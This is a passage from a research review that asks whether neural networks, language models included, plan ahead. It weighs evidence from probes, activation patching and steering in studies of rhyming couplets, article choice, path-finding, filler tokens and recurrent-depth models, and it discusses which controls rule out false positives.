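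The design of the path-finding task could explain the result for the second node. Each short problem has two correct routes and two decoys. The goal's only neighbours are the two correct second nodes, while the start has at least four neighbours, only two of which are correct. Even a network that has not worked out a route can therefore narrow down the second node more than the first from the list of edges. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also suggest that the second node is less uncertain.

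They also found that the prompt's activations had more mutual information with the correct route the network did not take than with a decoy. The ratio was 7.6 on short paths and 1.45 on long ones for networks with ordinary training. This is better evidence that the network computes something about the graph, because the correct routes and the decoys share no intermediate nodes. But on short paths, the network could raise the ratio by marking the goal's two neighbours, without comparing routes. The researchers say that mutual information is not a direct measure of planning. To test for planning, they would need to change the information about a later node and check whether the network chose a different first step.

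### Which controls catch a false positive

The three-state process is simple enough to predict how each control would turn out. The table assumes a network that tracks the process perfectly and a probe for the digit two steps ahead, which would score 83%:

| Control | Expected result | Catches the false positive? |
|---|---|---|
| Same probe on a network with random weights | Lower than 83% | No |
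| Probe trained on shuffled labels | About 50% | No |
| Probe given only the latest digit | 67% | No |
| Changing the belief from state A to state B | The next digit changes from 0 to 1 | No |
| Ideal forecast from the digits so far | 83%, the same as the probe | Yes |
| Scoring the probe only on the random digits | 50% | Yes |
| Swapping beliefs that agree on the next digit | Later forecasts change, but the next one doesn't | Yes |

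The first three controls fail, as they would for Black's forced capture in the chess puzzle, because the network did learn to track the process. The edit from A to B also fails, as it did for the network that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6, because the state determines both the next digit and the later ones.

The controls that work all use knowledge of the process that generates the digits. An ideal forecast shows how much of the future was predictable without a plan. Scoring only the random digits tests the probe where more than one continuation was possible. The last control edits the network's representation of later digits without changing what the process implies for the next digit. If the network's next digit were selected to fit a later one, this edit should change it.

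When no exact forecast is available, researchers can train a second network that lacks only the property they want to test. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary text while steering it along one of eight directions at each token. The direction stayed the same 95% of the time and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. A small transformer trained on this text learned to track the hidden direction, and a linear probe explained 49% of the variation in the ideal belief about it.

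Here too, a network that recognises the current direction can forecast the later one fairly well, because the direction has about a 60% chance of not moving over ten tokens. Jerpelea trained a second network on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, so it had no ring to learn. On the original text, the same kind of probe explained 41% for this network, compared with 49% for the first. Most of the first network's score therefore came from recognising the current direction, and only the remaining eight points could reflect knowledge of where it would go next. A network trained on unsteered text did much worse, and using it as the only control would have made the whole 49% look like knowledge of the ring.

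## The same tests applied to language models

Researchers can calculate the ideal forecast for the three-state process but not for English, so studies of language models compare their probes with cruder predictors, such as word frequencies. The better studies also intervene on the model, as researchers did with Leela and the Sokoban agents. The results vary with the model, the task and the position in the text, and two groups have reached different conclusions about the same family of models.

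### Several tokens from one vector

*Future Lens* set the pattern for this work in 2023. Pal and colleagues took one activation vector from GPT-J, at one layer and one position, and tried to recover the next token and the three after it. Linear probes did worse than copying the vector into GPT-J while it processed an unrelated prompt and letting the remaining layers finish the computation. For each layer, the researchers trained an artificial prompt of ten positions to extract as much as possible from the vector. This method worked best near the middle of the network, with an accuracy of over 48%.

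The transplant resembles activation patching, but it only tests whether the vector, with help from a specially trained prompt, is enough to produce the later tokens. It doesn't test whether GPT-J uses information about those tokens to choose the next one. The method also supplies the correct tokens in between, so when GPT-J has to produce "York", the input already contains "New". Part of the 48% therefore probably reflects GPT-J's ability to finish a phrase.

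Accuracy depended heavily on GPT-J's confidence. For the token after next, accuracy was 26% where GPT-J's confidence was below 30%, and 95% where it was above 90%. The researchers sampled only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. This favours predictable text, much as the chess researchers' filter favoured positions with a clear best line.

### Candidate rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

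In 2025, researchers at Anthropic changed the activations of the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote poetry. Hanna and Ameisen call this the only earlier study with causal evidence of planning in a language model (Ameisen worked on both studies). Given the line about the carrot, Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers broke Haiku's activations into features using trained substitutes for its feed-forward steps, similar to those in the study of the chess network BT4. At the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected a feature for "green", Haiku could end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same intervention at other positions had no effect.

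The "rabbit" features also affected the words before the rhyme. They promoted "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit, and suppressing them changed that wording. The example therefore meets both conditions that later work set for planning, because the features affect both the future word and what leads to it. It is also the closest parallel in language to steering the Sokoban agent onto another route. In both cases the researchers inserted a different plan and the network carried it out, which nobody has reported for Leela.

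Haiku's two simultaneous candidate words may resemble the two routes that the Sokoban agent builds for one box. But the experiments are evidence of lookahead and not of search, because they don't show Haiku working out how each line would turn out and choosing the better one.

In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their substitutes may have missed such features in the others, or Haiku may not always plan. Haiku is a closed model, so outside researchers have had to look for the mechanism in other models.

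### A smaller model improvises the same rhyme

Nainani and colleagues gave the line about the carrot to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, which produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." At each step of the model's line, they looked for a feature that met their criteria for planning, which require that a representation of a later word also shape the words leading to it.

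The analysis found no evidence that Gemma-2-2B planned the word "habit" in advance. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last position, where the model seems to have improvised, choosing the word from cues about sound and about compulsion ("had to grab"). The method could still have missed a plan, because the features it examined for each prediction may recover as little as 60% of the original result.

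The researchers then applied the method to 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model solves. The method classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. Some of these were ambiguous because the future token already appeared in the prompt, or because the intervention turned the output into nonsense.

In one of the planning cases, the program has to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. After the name of the list, the model writes a comma and then a sorting instruction that contains "1". When the researchers suppressed a feature that promotes "1", the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma, and "1" never appeared.

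The criteria are easier to meet than they look. Once a closing bracket replaces the comma, the sorting instruction can't follow, so "1" would disappear whatever the suppressed feature represented. The causality test for Sokoban is more demanding because the edit has to produce a specific alternative plan. An equivalent test here would replace "1" with "0" and check whether the program then sorts by the first element.

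Another planning case has a more serious problem. The task is to compute tetrahedral numbers with the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for the "2" back to a feature at the word "find" in the prompt. But "find" is the 18th token, at the end of "Write a function to find", and comes before "tetrahedral". Activations can't depend on later tokens, so those at "find" can't reflect which number the program should compute. Suppressing the feature did make the model switch to a different, incorrect program, but the feature must do something more general than plan this formula.

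The version of Gemma without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If its six failures had been spread at random over the 24 tasks, all six would have been planning tasks about one time in 80. The two groups therefore probably differ in some way that matters, but that may just be because the planning tasks are harder. By the same criteria, the untuned model often planned too, sometimes for the wrong token. On the tetrahedral task, it favoured both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign, and it wrote the right formula when the researchers suppressed the minus sign.

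### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested for lookahead of a single token, the shortest possible. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the natural continuation is "an accountant". A model has to write "a" or "an" before the noun, so it can choose reliably only if it has already computed something about the noun.

Researchers tested the Qwen-3 family of open models. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a", even where "an" was needed. The 4- and 8-billion models sometimes wrote "an" where it was needed, and the 14-billion model did so more than 80% of the time. In another task, the models completed sentences like "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the answer but produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". A probe might well detect the answer in these models even though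 they don't use the answer to choose the verb.

The researchers found features for the planned noun at the word "is". Setting these features to zero made models that had correctly written "an" less likely to do so, while multiplying them by five made models that had failed to write "an" much more likely to do so. Multiplying random features did not help. The noun features mostly act through other features that promote the article, since their effect was much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed.

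When the right article was "a", these interventions did almost nothing, although the models had roughly as many planning features active. "A" is the more common article, and the models produce it by default. Similarly, when a node in the tree task has only one child, the transformer can take the right step without a plan. A test of whether a plan matters therefore has to use cases where the default is wrong.

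Even for "an", the noun features don't work like a general plan. When the researchers steered models with these features, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put an article before it.

### Couplets in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen also had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, and about 80% of its endings at least matched the vowel. In the larger models, much of the computation behind the rhyme happens late in the second line. Features that signal the approaching end of the line make the network attend back to the end of the first line and copy its rhyme sound.

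To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. This steering led the 14-billion-parameter model to produce the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets, and it also changed the wording before the rhyme. If the model had been writing towards the new rhyme, the new wording should have made that rhyme easier to reach. To check this, the researchers removed the last word and had the model finish the line with the steering still on. The model was about as likely to produce the new rhyme after its original wording as after the new wording. With the steering off, the new wording still led to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

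The change in wording alone would have looked like evidence of planning. The researchers could distinguish planning from a general disturbance of the text by checking whether the new words set up the new rhyme. They did find some features that promote a specific word shortly before it appears, such as one for "night" just before "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets.

### Steering 23 models

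A study with the opposite emphasis appeared at about the same time. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3, and concluded that implicit planning is universal among them. Their steering vector is simple to compute:

v = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the original rhyme)

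The averages come from 85 first lines for each rhyme, all at the same position and layer. The researchers then added v at a single position near the end of a new first line. Without steering, for example, Gemma 2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In all but the weakest models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the original one.

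In most models, steering worked only at the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers. An edit there is close to changing the prompt. If the network processes "wing" as if it were a word like "night", it will look for a rhyme with "night" whether it plans the line or improvises at the end. For the same reason, changing the goal's activations before the tree transformer's first layer had a large effect. The steering shows that the network depends on the first line's rhyme, as any rhyming model must.

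The better evidence comes from a test Maar and colleagues call regeneration. They took the second line a model had written, removed its last word, and had the model complete it again without seeing the first line. The model could then infer the rhyme only from the remaining words of the second line. Every model still produced words from the intended rhyme family more often than chance, and steered lines gave similar results for the new rhyme.

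This seems to contradict the couplet results for Qwen-3, but both could be right. Removing only the last word leaves the words before it, and "bathed in a golden" strongly suggests "light". A model that prepares its rhyme only in the last few words would pass the regeneration test without planning the whole line. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry rhyme information into the second line. In four examples, copying these heads' steered activations into an unsteered run reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect the output only near the end of the second. Hanna and Ameisen's search for rhyme features also missed a fair number, which would weaken their steering.

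Maar and colleagues also steered models' answers to questions towards nouns that take "a" or "an". The choice of article shifted in the right direction in all 23 models, whereas Hanna and Ameisen found reliable choices only in models with at least 14 billion parameters. The two studies set different thresholds for evidence. Maar and colleagues counted a small shift in how often a model writes "an", while Hanna and Ameisen required the model to choose the right article by itself.

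### A decodable rhyme that most models don't use

The line break is a more informative place to test than the last word. The rhyme word isn't there, so a network can have information about the rhyme at the line break only if it has copied or computed it. Ma and Rui used probes and activation patching at both positions in three families of open models.

The probes predicted the word that would end the second line, which came on average eight tokens after the line break. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word after it. In the Gemma-3 family, this gap grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. There was no clear gap in the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models.

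The failure to decode ordinary text at that distance is a weak comparison, because the end of a rhyming line is much easier to predict. A predictor given only the first line's last word, "fright", could often guess "night", and would be a stronger baseline. The comparison with later positions does show that the information is concentrated at the line break, but the same pattern would appear if the network had just copied the last word there.

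For patching, Ma and Rui used pairs of prompts such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied activations from the second prompt into the first and counted how often the model switched to the second rhyme. After a successful patch, one model completed "and hoped that" with "someone would appear". The results when they patched all layers at one position were:

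| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time and found that the last word stops mattering around layer 30, where the line break starts to matter instead. The line break's effect peaks at 63% at layer 33. Steering gave the same pattern in the three largest models. The pattern also agrees with Maar and colleagues' steering experiments, where the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

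In the other large models, probes can decode the rhyme at the line break, but patching it has almost no effect, as with the opponent's reply in Leela's puzzles. The language models can still get the rhyme from the last word, so the result shows that they don't need the copy at the line break, but not whether they ever use it.

The evidence from Gemma-3-27B is also weaker than that from Haiku. Five attention heads, which move information from the last word to the line break, account for about 90% of the effect, but they may be moving only a rhyme sound, whereas Haiku had features for particular words. The prompts already contained the start of the second line, and Ma and Rui measured only its final rhyme, so they did not test whether the model composes the line to reach that rhyme. The estimates are rough because they come from five pairs of prompts, and the effect at layer 33 ranged from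 40% to 90% between pairs.

### Events in stories

A rhyme is an unusually clear target. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for a less clear one, the kind of event that comes next in a story. Four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories. Another language model then marked 23,355 events and recorded whether each changed a character's mind, a relationship, the outside world or more than one of these.

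At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the types of later events. The researchers scored them by average precision, which measures how well a probe ranks the cases where a type occurs above those where it doesn't. For at least the next four events, the probes in every model beat a baseline that used only how common each type is. Compared with predictors that received an embedding (a numerical summary) of the same text, the probes had a significant advantage only for the next event.

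A text predictor is one of the stronger baselines in the work on language models because it estimates how much anyone could predict from the story so far. For the next event, the probes on the model OLMo scored 0.229 above the baseline of event frequencies but only 0.090 above the better text predictor. Text alone accounts for about 60% of OLMo's gain, and for between 57% and 81% across the four models. A stronger text predictor might account for more, so the remaining advantage doesn't prove that the probes found information only the network's own plans could supply.

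The researchers steered two of the models using the probe for changes in relationships. In OLMo, at the second-highest strength, steering in one direction raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and steering in the other lowered it by 24. In Gemma, which had the highest probe scores of the four models, strong steering in either direction reduced the share and often produced broken text. Steering therefore worked better in OLMo despite its lower probe scores, much as steering the Sokoban agent worked best at a different layer from the one where probes were most accurate.

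Even in OLMo, the causal result is not evidence of a plan for the next event, because the researchers steered at every token from the beginning of the story. This may have made the whole story more concerned with relationships. A probe could also forecast the next event from the story's theme, since a story about a quarrel will probably contain more quarrelling. To test for a plan, the researchers would have to change the activations at the end of one event and see whether both the next event and the text that prepares for it changed.

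### Models trained to reason

Some language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that trained transformers on star graphs, asked how much of the reasoning and the answer could be decoded before the model wrote them. They studied Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained by reinforcement learning to reason about their 12 tasks.

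One task, Parity, asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. Without writing out any reasoning, the models did little better than chance. The table shows the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer as each model worked through the list:

| Point in the reasoning | 7-billion model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| After the third-last digit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| After the second-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
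| After the last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The probe can decode the answer only once the model has finished counting. Similarly, when the task was to decide whether two points in a graph are connected, the probe could decode the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or cycle. The probe was non-linear and had more capacity than the linear probes used in most of this work, so it is unlikely to have missed the answer because it was too simple.

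On easier questions about common knowledge, the probe could often find an answer within the first few tokens of the reasoning. But in almost all tasks, this early reading was less accurate than the answer the model gave when it had to reply immediately. It seems to be a rough first guess that the models usually improved by reasoning. A confident reading suggests that the question is easy, so Xu and colleagues skipped the reasoning in such cases. With Qwen3-32B, this happened on 16.2% of common-sense questions, and average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

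The same study contains an example of the predictability confound. On Parity, a probe at the start of the reasoning predicted its total length well, but that length is roughly proportional to the length of the list, so the size of the input was enough to predict it. In the graph task, the length depends on the path between the two points, and the probe did much worse. Similarly, tokens further ahead were easier to decode in Parity and the graph task, where the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning follows a regular pattern.

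Xu and colleagues did not change the activations, so none of these probe readings shows which information the models use. The Parity results are strong evidence that these two models do not compute the answer early, but a model could still plan its method, such as counting the digits one by one, before computing the result.

### Paths the model doesn't take

A planner that compares alternatives should represent some of the options it rejects. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found traces of unused correct routes in path-finding networks, and Cruz found two lines of play in Leela. *Before the Choice* looked for representations of alternative paths in a language model choosing between paths in small symbolic worlds.

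The main test, specified in advance, was negative. The probe had to identify what would have followed from an option the model did not choose, and it counted as correct only if it was right for both worlds in a matched pair. It succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, while a baseline given only the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%.

A follow-up found that the test could have produced a false positive, because a probe that has identified the chosen option can sometimes find the other by elimination. The author therefore built pairs of worlds in which the model chooses A and rejects B and C both times. In one world only B leads anywhere, and in the other only C does. The activation vectors that represent arriving at B and C are identical across the two worlds, so a decoder that has only the choice and these vectors must give the same answer twice, for an accuracy of 50%.

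The probe reached 52.1%, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.18), although it passed the positive controls that check whether it can detect a signal. The network may still represent rejected paths elsewhere, or in a form this probe can't read. Without the matched worlds, a probe that worked by elimination could easily have looked like evidence that the model considers alternatives.

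## Which results carry over to language models

Researchers have run different tests on chess, Sokoban, path-finding and language models, so a result that seems to be missing in one kind of network may just be untested there. The table sorts the evidence by test. "Shown" means that at least one experiment found the effect. It does not indicate how common the effect is.

| Test | Chess (Leela) | Sokoban (DRC agents) | Graph path-finders | Language models |
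|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding above a strong baseline | Untested: the baseline was a random network | Untested: the route baseline saw at most nine squares | Untested | Shown for the next event in a story |
| Causal effect of the decoded direction | Untested, apart from inconclusive informal attempts | Shown, most strongly for boxes | Untested, though replacing whole activations has an effect | Shown in a few models, absent at the line break in most |
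| Later steps influence earlier ones | Shown, mainly in puzzles with sacrifices | Shown | Shown in the tree transformer, absent in networks with the star-graph shortcut | Shown over a few words |
| Several branches held at once | Shown in a small set of puzzles | Shown for the routes of one box | Shown in networks that merge sets of reachable nodes | Shown for two rhyme words in Claude 3.5 Haiku, absent in a test of rejected paths |
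| Benefit from extra computation | Untested: the network makes a single pass | Shown | Shown in networks trained from scratch to use it | Shown, but not for planning |

Language models are ahead only in the first row. Jung and colleagues compared their probes with predictors given the same story, while nobody seems to have tested the chess or Sokoban probes against such a strong baseline. So even for the networks with the best evidence of planning, we don't know how much of the future a good predictor could guess.

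The other rows make language models look more successful than any single one has been shown to be, because the successes come from different models. DRC agents pass four of the five tests, whereas the language model results are spread across Haiku, which held two candidate rhymes, Gemma-3-27B, which used the rhyme information at the line break, and Qwen-3 14B, which usually chose "an" when the coming noun needed it. Researchers also mostly steered these models with features or average activation differences instead of a probe's own weights, so the second row fits them less closely than it fits Sokoban.

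### What one positive result is worth

Suppose researchers had run two tests on 50 networks known to plan and 50 known not to. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A lookahead probe gives a positive result on 45 of the planners and 30 of the others. An intervention succeeds on 30 of the planners and 3 of the others. For a new network,

odds after a positive = odds before × (positive rate on planners / positive rate on non-planners)

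If the network had a 20% chance of being a planner before the test, the odds were 0.25. A positive probe result multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which gives 0.375, or a probability of 27%. A positive intervention result multiplies the original odds by 0.6/0.06 = 10, which gives 2.5, or a probability of 71%.

| Test | Positive on planners | Positive on non-planners | Chance of planning after a positive | After a negative |
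|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead probe | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Intervention | 60% | 6% | 71% | 10% |

The probe detects more of the planners, but its positive results are much weaker evidence that a network plans. Its negative results are more useful, because the probe misses few planners.

If both tests are positive, the probability should stay close to 71%, because a positive intervention nearly guarantees a positive probe. An intervention that steers with the probe's own weights can hardly succeed where the probe has found nothing. Multiplying the odds by 15, which gives 79%, would be correct only if the tests made their mistakes independently.

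The rates also have to be measured on enough networks. A test that gave no positives on five non-planners could still have a false-positive rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 5% would require testing 59 non-planners and getting no positives.

### Why published cases don't supply these rates

The published cases include only a few networks that are well established as planners or non-planners. Networks that are known not to plan but whose future behavior is predictable are even rarer. A transformer that had learned the star-graph shortcut would be an excellent negative control, but nobody seems to have trained a lookahead probe on one. Most papers also report accuracy averaged over many positions, with no threshold set in advance for a positive result.

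Ma and Rui come closest to measuring the probe's error rates. They tested 14 language models for rhyme information at the line break. At least six had a clear probe signal there, but patching had a clear effect in only one. If we treated the other 13 as non-planners, the probe's false-positive rate would be at least 5 in 13. But those models may plan their rhymes at another position, and we can learn almost nothing from a single success about how often the probe detects planners.

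It is also unclear which tasks to count when deciding whether a language model plans. Nainani and colleagues found that one model planned on some programming tasks and improvised on others, so whether it plans depends on the task. They left ambiguous cases out of their figures. Their test was positive for planning on 54% of the remaining tasks, but on only 22% of all 60.

Matched controls can show that a test is misleading even without a full set of rates. Some language models reason without writing by feeding their last activation vector, called a latent thought, back in as the next input. Earlier work found what looked like a search in one such model, Coconut. On a graph task, its latent thoughts first gave weight to several possible nodes and then concentrated on those that lead to the goal. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same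 pattern in a control model that used fixed, learned tokens instead of latent thoughts and fed nothing back.

The pattern is therefore not evidence that the feedback carries out a search. It could still be a sign of planning, because the control model solved 95% of the graph problems and may have searched in some other way.

No published study appears to have run the same pipeline on both a known planner and a language model. Wu and colleagues applied their myopic training to a synthetic task and to GPT-2, but the network in the synthetic task stores values for later use and does not plan.

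Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used the same mutual-information method on formal grammar, path-finding and web text, but they measured how far ahead the computation reaches only for grammar and paths, and looked for unused routes only in path-finding. On web text, they examined where the network keeps information about its next token, which doesn't test for a plan. They found most of that information in the last layers and the most recent 16 tokens. They also trained a separate compression network for each analysis, so the method itself varied slightly.

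### Reasons to expect similar mechanisms

Leela is a better precedent for language models than a network built for a research paper, because nobody trained it to demonstrate look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues call their results an existence proof of complex algorithms in networks like Leela. They add that the results "certainly don't allow immediate conclusions about LLMs" and that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

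Training may also push language models to look ahead. Leela learned to imitate moves that a tree search had chosen by looking ahead, and a language model learns to imitate text whose writers often knew how a sentence or an argument would end. In both cases, representing a later step can help the network predict the current one. This incentive is probably weaker in text, because most words are fairly predictable from what came before.

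Some results may also carry over because the models share an architecture. Brinkmann and colleagues expect the motifs in their tree transformer to help researchers understand more complex models. They note that its deduction heads resemble induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by finding its earlier occurrence, and that its first layer resembles heads that copy from the previous token. Researchers have found both induction heads and previous-token heads in pretrained language models. But these heads are general-purpose, and a model can have both kinds without combining them to perform a backward search.

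The architectural argument is weaker for the other two networks known to plan. The DRC agent is not a transformer. Leela is one, but it lacks a language model's one-way flow of information.

### Reasons to doubt it

Researchers know where to probe Leela and the Sokoban agent, because both networks store information about a future move on or near the squares involved. In a language model, a future word has no position until the model writes it. In Gemma-3-27B, the position that controls the rhyme changes partway through the network. A negative result in a language model may therefore mean only that the researchers probed the wrong place.

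The known cases also tend to have one correct continuation. A tree has a single path to the goal, and the chess filter kept puzzles with a single best line. By contrast, a couplet whose first line ends in "fright" could end in "night", "light" or "sight". A language model might plan the sound early without determining the word. A probe for the exact word would miss that plan, and a probe for the sound might detect only a copy of the first line's ending. Plans for an argument or a program may not correspond to any particular token.

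Researchers also chose the language-model examples because they seemed to require lookahead. Filtering the chess positions this way made it hard to say how often Leela looks ahead. Couplets are just as unrepresentative of ordinary text, so it is also hard to say how often language models look ahead.

Unlike Leela, a language model can also plan by writing an outline or a chain of reasoning and then reading it back, so it has less need to hold a complete plan in its activations. In the digit-counting task that Xu, Yu and colleagues studied, the answer became decodable only after the model had written out the whole count.

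*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that these results do not carry over easily to language models. The paper applies the Coconut method to graph questions, using both pretrained models and small transformers trained from scratch. Removing every latent thought from the four pretrained models, which had up to 1.7 billion parameters, lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. In the fine-tuned GPT-2, the final answer dominated the readout from the first step, with no progression through the intermediate nodes. The model had apparently computed the answer while processing the question and then copied it from step to step.

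The transformers trained from scratch represented several possible next steps. Removing the latent thoughts cut a two-layer network's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. This drop probably overstates what the latent thoughts contribute. Each question has two answer options, so guessing between them would score about 50%. At 13.8%, the network is probably often producing neither, which suggests that the removal disrupts it more generally.

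The networks trained from scratch were also given a simpler version of the task, with only 40 symbols, so pretraining was not the only difference. Even so, nearly the same training method led to different strategies on closely related problems. A mechanism found in a small network trained from scratch is therefore a poor guide to what a pretrained model will do.

### Filler tokens

In Sokoban, thinking steps improved both the agent's play and the plan that probes read from its memory. One way to give a language model extra computation is to put meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. Early tests on commercial models found no benefit. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) found clear gains in two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% in DeepSeek V3 and from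 18% to 36% in Kimi K2. On questions that required remembered facts, the gains ranged from 3 to 18 percentage points.

The researchers could also decode what the models computed at the dots. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two remembered numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

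The model also used this information. The researchers ran pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored activations at 100 dots from the first question to the second. In 13% of pairs, the model then answered the second question with the first question's answer.

The model does extra computation over the dots, but that computation isn't planning. The two atomic numbers are steps in a calculation, and the model never writes them down, so they aren't a plan for future tokens. On the systems of equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order as in a single pass without dots, but spread over more positions. The dots seem to give the model more room for a calculation it could already do.

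Knowing an atomic number doesn't help predict the next dot. The model must therefore compute the number at the dots either for use at a later token (pre-caching) or because it runs the same circuits at every position (the circuit sharing that Rofin and colleagues describe). The resemblance to a single pass fits circuit sharing slightly better, since neither model was specially trained with dots.

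The result also gives some support to Brinkmann and colleagues' expectation. Like the register tokens in the tree transformer, the dots hold partial results that the final position combines. But the tree transformer computes its partial results before it reads the goal, while the dots helped only when they came after the question.

Unlike dots, each thinking step also runs the network again on its own earlier results, which allows a longer chain of dependent steps. A language model can process a given row of dots in parallel, so the dots add room for computation but don't lengthen that chain.

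### Repeating the same layers

Recurrent-depth language models are a closer match for the Sokoban agent, because they run the same block of layers several times before producing each token. Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model of this kind, in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*. They gave it 260 multiple-choice questions and read off its preferred answer after each of 30 passes through the block.

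In 32% of cases, Huginn favoured one answer for at least three rounds and then switched to another. Accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the rest. The model's preferences also took 54% more rounds to settle when the wrong answers were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated to the question. Cui and Ye interpret this as search with backtracking.

A network that gradually accumulated evidence would behave in much the same way. Its top-ranked answer would change whenever later evidence outweighed earlier evidence, and it would take longer to separate similar answers. Only 52% of the switches between answers ended on the correct one. All four options were already in the prompt, so the model had no sequence of future steps to find.

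*Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes experiments that spliced states between runs of a model with added recurrent layers. The state behaved like one program moving forward step by step rather than several candidates held at once. However, training had supervised each step, which probably encouraged a single line of computation.

The benefit of extra computation is easy to overstate. The standard way to measure it is to stop a model after fewer rounds and see how much worse its predictions become. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) found that this substantially exaggerates the contribution of the later rounds, plausibly because a model trained to use many rounds does not work well when stopped after a few. Experiments that delete latent thoughts have a similar problem. The Sokoban experiments largely avoid this because they give the agent more time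 than usual.

Extra computation may also matter least on tasks where one would expect the model to search. When Aswal and colleagues removed Coconut's latent thoughts, its accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 97.8% on the graph task, but from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic problems.

### Training a model to look ahead

*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) combined extra computation with an explicit incentive to look ahead. Before the model writes a token, it feeds its own activations back in for several steps, and each of these latent tokens is trained to predict a different future token. This could help in a puzzle like Sudoku, where a cell might seem to allow either 1 or 3 until a later cell turns out to require the 3.

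The researchers trained two-layer transformers from scratch and compared them with ordinary training and with pause tokens, which are filler tokens that the model sees during training:

| Task | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9 × 9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Graph questions | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

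The maze result is weak because the gain over ordinary training was only six mazes in a test set of about 200. On the small Sudokus, extra computation explains part of the gain, since pause tokens alone provided 8 of the 15.5 points. It can't easily explain the rest, because an ordinary network with 32 layers reached only 80%, and pause tokens gave no benefit on the full-size Sudokus.

The networks also did worse when the researchers stopped later latent tokens from influencing earlier ones. This suggests that the network looks ahead, using information about later cells to fill in the current one. A probe would add little here, because training already forces the latent tokens to predict the future. A more informative test would be to change the latent token for a later cell from 3 to 1 and see whether the network then chose a different number for the first cell.

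The benefit almost disappeared when Noci and colleagues added the method to pretrained language models. The billion-parameter OLMo 2 solved 38.0% of school mathematics problems without the method, 39.0% with four latent tokens and 37.9% with six. The smaller Qwen 2.5 gained at most 0.7 percentage points on the same problems and nothing on Sudoku. The researchers suggest that pretrained models may already have learned to look ahead. The models may also be hard to retrain, and accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

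To link a gain from extra computation to planning, researchers would have to show that the plan itself improves, as they did in Sokoban. They could put filler tokens between the two lines of a couplet and check whether the upcoming rhyme becomes easier to decode as the model's rhymes improve. If removing the decoded rhyme then cancelled the improvement, the extra computation would have improved the rhymes by improving the plan.
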